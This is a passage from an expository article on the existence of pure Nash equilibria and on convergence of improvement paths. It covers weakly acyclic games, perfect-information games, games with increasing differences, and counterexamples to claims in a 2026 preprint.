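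But whenever someone is missing, at least one absent person would gain by coming, so the number of guests is a weak potential. In the only pure equilibrium, all three are at the party. If people reconsider in a random order, they reach it with probability 1, because from any profile there is some chance that the next few moves are all arrivals.

### Games with perfect information

In a game with perfect information, players move one after another and see all the earlier moves, as in chess. Every finite game of this kind has a pure equilibrium. Backward induction finds one by working out the best choice at each final decision, then at the decisions before those, and so on back to the start.

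Milchtaich uses a small game of this kind to show that a weakly acyclic game can still have cycles. Player 1 goes left (L) or right (R), and player 2 then chooses $l$ or $r$. The payoffs are (3, 2) after L and $l$, (0, 3) after L and $r$, (1, 0) after R and $l$, and (2, 1) after R and $r$. Player 2 prefers $r$ in both cases, so player 1 expects 0 from L and 2 from R, and chooses R.

A strategy for player 2 is a plan for both cases, so $lr$ means $l$ after L and $r$ after R. The last number in each cell is the weak potential, minus the length of the shortest improvement path to the equilibrium:

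| | $ll$ | $lr$ | $rl$ | $rr$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 3, 2; −2 | 3, 2; −2 | 0, 3; −2 | 0, 3; −1 |
| **R** | 1, 0; −1 | 2, 1; −3 | 1, 0; −1 | 2, 1; 0 |

The players can cycle by best replies:

(L, $rl$) → (R, $rl$) → (R, $lr$) → (L, $lr$) → (L, $rl$).

The problem starts at the second move, where player 2 gains by choosing $r$ instead of $l$ after R but also changes the plan for L from $r$ to $l$. The change to the plan for L does not affect player 2's payoff while player 1 goes right, but it gives player 1 a reason to go left. The weak potential falls from −1 to −3 at this move. If player 2 changed only the plan for R, play would reach the equilibrium at (R, $rr$).

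Kukushkin proved in 2002 that improvement paths cannot cycle if players never change their plans for positions that play does not reach. It follows that every finite game with perfect information is weakly acyclic, even if players make only best replies. If each player has only one decision to make in the whole game, no improvement path can cycle, even without this restriction.

### Equilibria in every subgame

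Mirrokni and Skopalik proved that checking weak acyclicity is PSPACE-complete for some games with short descriptions, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira therefore looked for sufficient conditions in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2011). They proved that a finite game is weakly acyclic, even under best replies, if every subgame has exactly one pure equilibrium, where a subgame is any game that remains after removing some of the players' strategies.

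Their proof assumes the theorem holds for all smaller games. Suppose that best replies from some profile $s$ never reach the equilibrium $e$. Consider the subgame made up of all strategies that appear in profiles reachable from $s$ by best replies.

- If this subgame contains $e$, the players can reach a profile in which some player uses their strategy from $e$. Keep that player's strategy fixed. The rest is a smaller game whose only equilibrium is $e$, so best replies by the others lead there.
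- If it does not contain $e$, it is smaller than the full game and has its own equilibrium, which the players can reach from $s$. That profile is not an equilibrium of the full game, so some player has a best reply that leads out of it. But the subgame already includes every strategy that such moves use, so the profile cannot be its equilibrium.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. The party game meets the condition. For instance, if Cal cannot come, the only equilibrium is that Ben comes alone, and if Cal is certain to come, the only equilibrium is that all three come. But the condition is not necessary for weak acyclicity. The perfect-information game is weakly acyclic, but if player 2 could use only the plans $lr$ and $rl$, the players would cycle as in matching pennies.

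Additional equilibria in the subgames can prevent players from reaching an equilibrium. Suppose each guest no longer cares whether to come once the other two are there. The party of three is still an equilibrium, and every subgame still has at least one. But when two guests are present, the third gains nothing by joining, and one of the two still wants to leave, so the guests cycle forever from any other profile. Fabrikant and colleagues use a game with this structure to show that, with three players, having at least one equilibrium in every subgame does not guarantee that players can reach an equilibrium. Yamamori and Takahashi proved that it does with two players.

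### A pure equilibrium out of reach

In this version of matching pennies, a win pays 2 and a loss 0, and each player has a third strategy, X:

| | H | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **X** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

The profile (X, X) is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. At (H, T), the row player's best reply is T, which continues the old cycle. But switching to X also raises the row player's payoff, from 0 to 1, and the column player would then move to X as well. The game is therefore weakly acyclic if players can make any improving move, but not if they make only best replies.

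If the row player's payoff at (X, T) is lowered from 1 to 0, the game still has a strict pure equilibrium, but no improvement path from the four pennies profiles reaches it, as with the option Out. The game does not even have a weak potential. For any function $P$, one of the four pennies profiles has a value at least as high as the other three. That profile is not an equilibrium, and its only profitable deviation leads to another of the four, so no profitable deviation from it raises $P$.

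Fabrikant and colleagues proved that if a two-player game has a pure equilibrium and one player has only two strategies, then from every profile some path of best replies leads to an equilibrium. To keep cycling, the player with two strategies would have to keep switching between them. When that player switches to their strategy from the equilibrium, either the other player is already at a best reply, which makes the profile an equilibrium, or the other player can reach the equilibrium by moving to their own strategy from it.

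A modeller can force a potential on any finite game by changing the payoffs, but this does not show that the original game has a pure equilibrium. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (Lakheshar and Rezagholi, 2026) gives all players a common payoff function that is constant on each cycle. In matching pennies, this makes all four profiles equilibria. The method helps simulated learners converge. In tests on 1,000 random games with two players and ten strategies each, learners converged in 96.6% of the altered games, compared with 8.6% of the originals.

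### Monotone best replies

Another proof that pure equilibria exist does not use a function on strategy profiles. Suppose that each player's strategies are numbers and that the game has increasing differences, meaning that a player gains at least as much from switching to a higher strategy when the others' strategies are higher. Then a player's lowest best reply never falls when the others raise their strategies.

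Consider a finite game in which a player's lowest and highest best replies never fall when the others' strategies rise. All players start at their lowest strategies and, in each round, switch simultaneously to their lowest best replies. Nobody can move down in the first round. In each later round, the others' strategies are at least as high as before, so each player's lowest best reply is too. Because the game is finite, the strategies eventually stop rising, and the result is a pure equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives any player a lower strategy. Starting from the highest strategies and using the highest best replies gives the highest equilibrium.

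This is a special case of a fixed-point theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955. The theorem applies to any order-preserving map from a complete lattice to itself. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Donald Topkis and Xavier Vives used the theorem to prove that games with strategic complements have pure equilibria. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives, 2024) surveys later work, including applications to incomplete information and mechanism design.

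The four-step test requires $D_i = D_j$, meaning that each player's switch changes the other's gain from switching by the same amount, which can be positive, negative or zero. Increasing differences require $D_i$ and $D_j$ to be at least zero when both switches are upward, but allow them to differ.

Cournot competition between three firms with linear demand has an exact potential, but each firm wants to produce less when the others produce more. With two firms, reversing the order of one firm's outputs gives a game of complements. With three, at least two firms would still have their outputs in the same order, so reversing orders cannot give a game of complements.

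The reverse can also happen. Let three players choose numbers between −1 and 1, with payoffs

$$u_1 = x_1(2x_2 + x_3) - 2x_1^2, \quad u_2 = x_2(2x_3 + x_1) - 2x_2^2, \quad u_3 = x_3(2x_1 + x_2) - 2x_3^2.$$

The cross-derivatives are all positive, so the game has increasing differences. Player 1's best reply is $(2x_2 + x_3)/4$. If everyone starts at −1, they all move to −3/4, then to −9/16, and so on towards the equilibrium at 0. But each player reacts twice as strongly to the next player round the circle as that player reacts in return. With these ratios, Ewerhart's condition rules out every kind of ordinal potential.

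A finite game with increasing differences has a weak potential if each player's strategies are numbers. Suppose players start from any profile and make only upward moves that benefit them, until no such move remains. Then they make only downward moves to best replies. When one player moves down, the others' gains from moving up can only shrink, so nobody wants to move up again. The downward moves must end, and the final profile is an equilibrium.

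### A claim about total payoffs

Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, proposes a condition on the sum of all players' payoffs, $U$. At each profile, the profitable deviations to best replies must either all raise $U$ or all lower it. Luckraz claims that a finite game that meets this condition at every profile has a pure equilibrium, provided that no two profiles have the same total. The claim is still in the version of July 2026, but a slight change to matching pennies disproves it:

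| | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1, −1; $U = 0$ | −1, 1.01; $U = 0.01$ |
| **T** | −1, 1.03; $U = 0.03$ | 1.02, −1; $U = 0.02$ |

The four totals are different. Each profile has only one profitable deviation, so all the profitable deviations from it move the total in the same direction, as the condition requires. The players still cycle from (H, H) to (H, T), (T, T), (T, H) and back, so there is no pure equilibrium.

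Luckraz wrongly argues that $U$ must keep moving in one direction along any path of best replies. The condition allows the direction to differ between profiles, and here $U$ rises at three moves and falls at the fourth. Luckraz also concludes that any profile with the highest total is an equilibrium, but (T, H) has the highest total and the row player gains by leaving it. The theorem becomes true if the direction is the same at every profile, because either $U$ or $-U$ then rises with every profitable move to a best reply, so those moves cannot cycle.

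A second existence theorem in the preprint fails more broadly. It uses several functions $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$ and requires some weighted sum of them to rise at each profitable deviation, with weights that may depend on the deviation. Every finite game meets this requirement, because the functions can be the players' payoffs, with all the weight on the deviator's. The proof adds up the weights over all the deviations and assumes that the resulting single function rises at each of them. In matching pennies, this function is twice the sum of the two payoffs, which is always zero, so it never rises.

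Luckraz derives the existence theorem for games with increasing differences from this result. The theorem is true, but proving it takes Tarski's argument or the climbing argument above. In the same preprint, Luckraz claims that a three-player game with increasing differences has no ordinal potential. Each player chooses 0 or 1. Choosing 1 is better than choosing 0 if at least one other player also chooses 1, and equally good otherwise. Luckraz's calculation compares the sizes of the gains, so it rules out only an exact potential. The game has an ordinal potential, which equals 0 when at most one player chooses 1, 1 when two do, and 2 when all three do.
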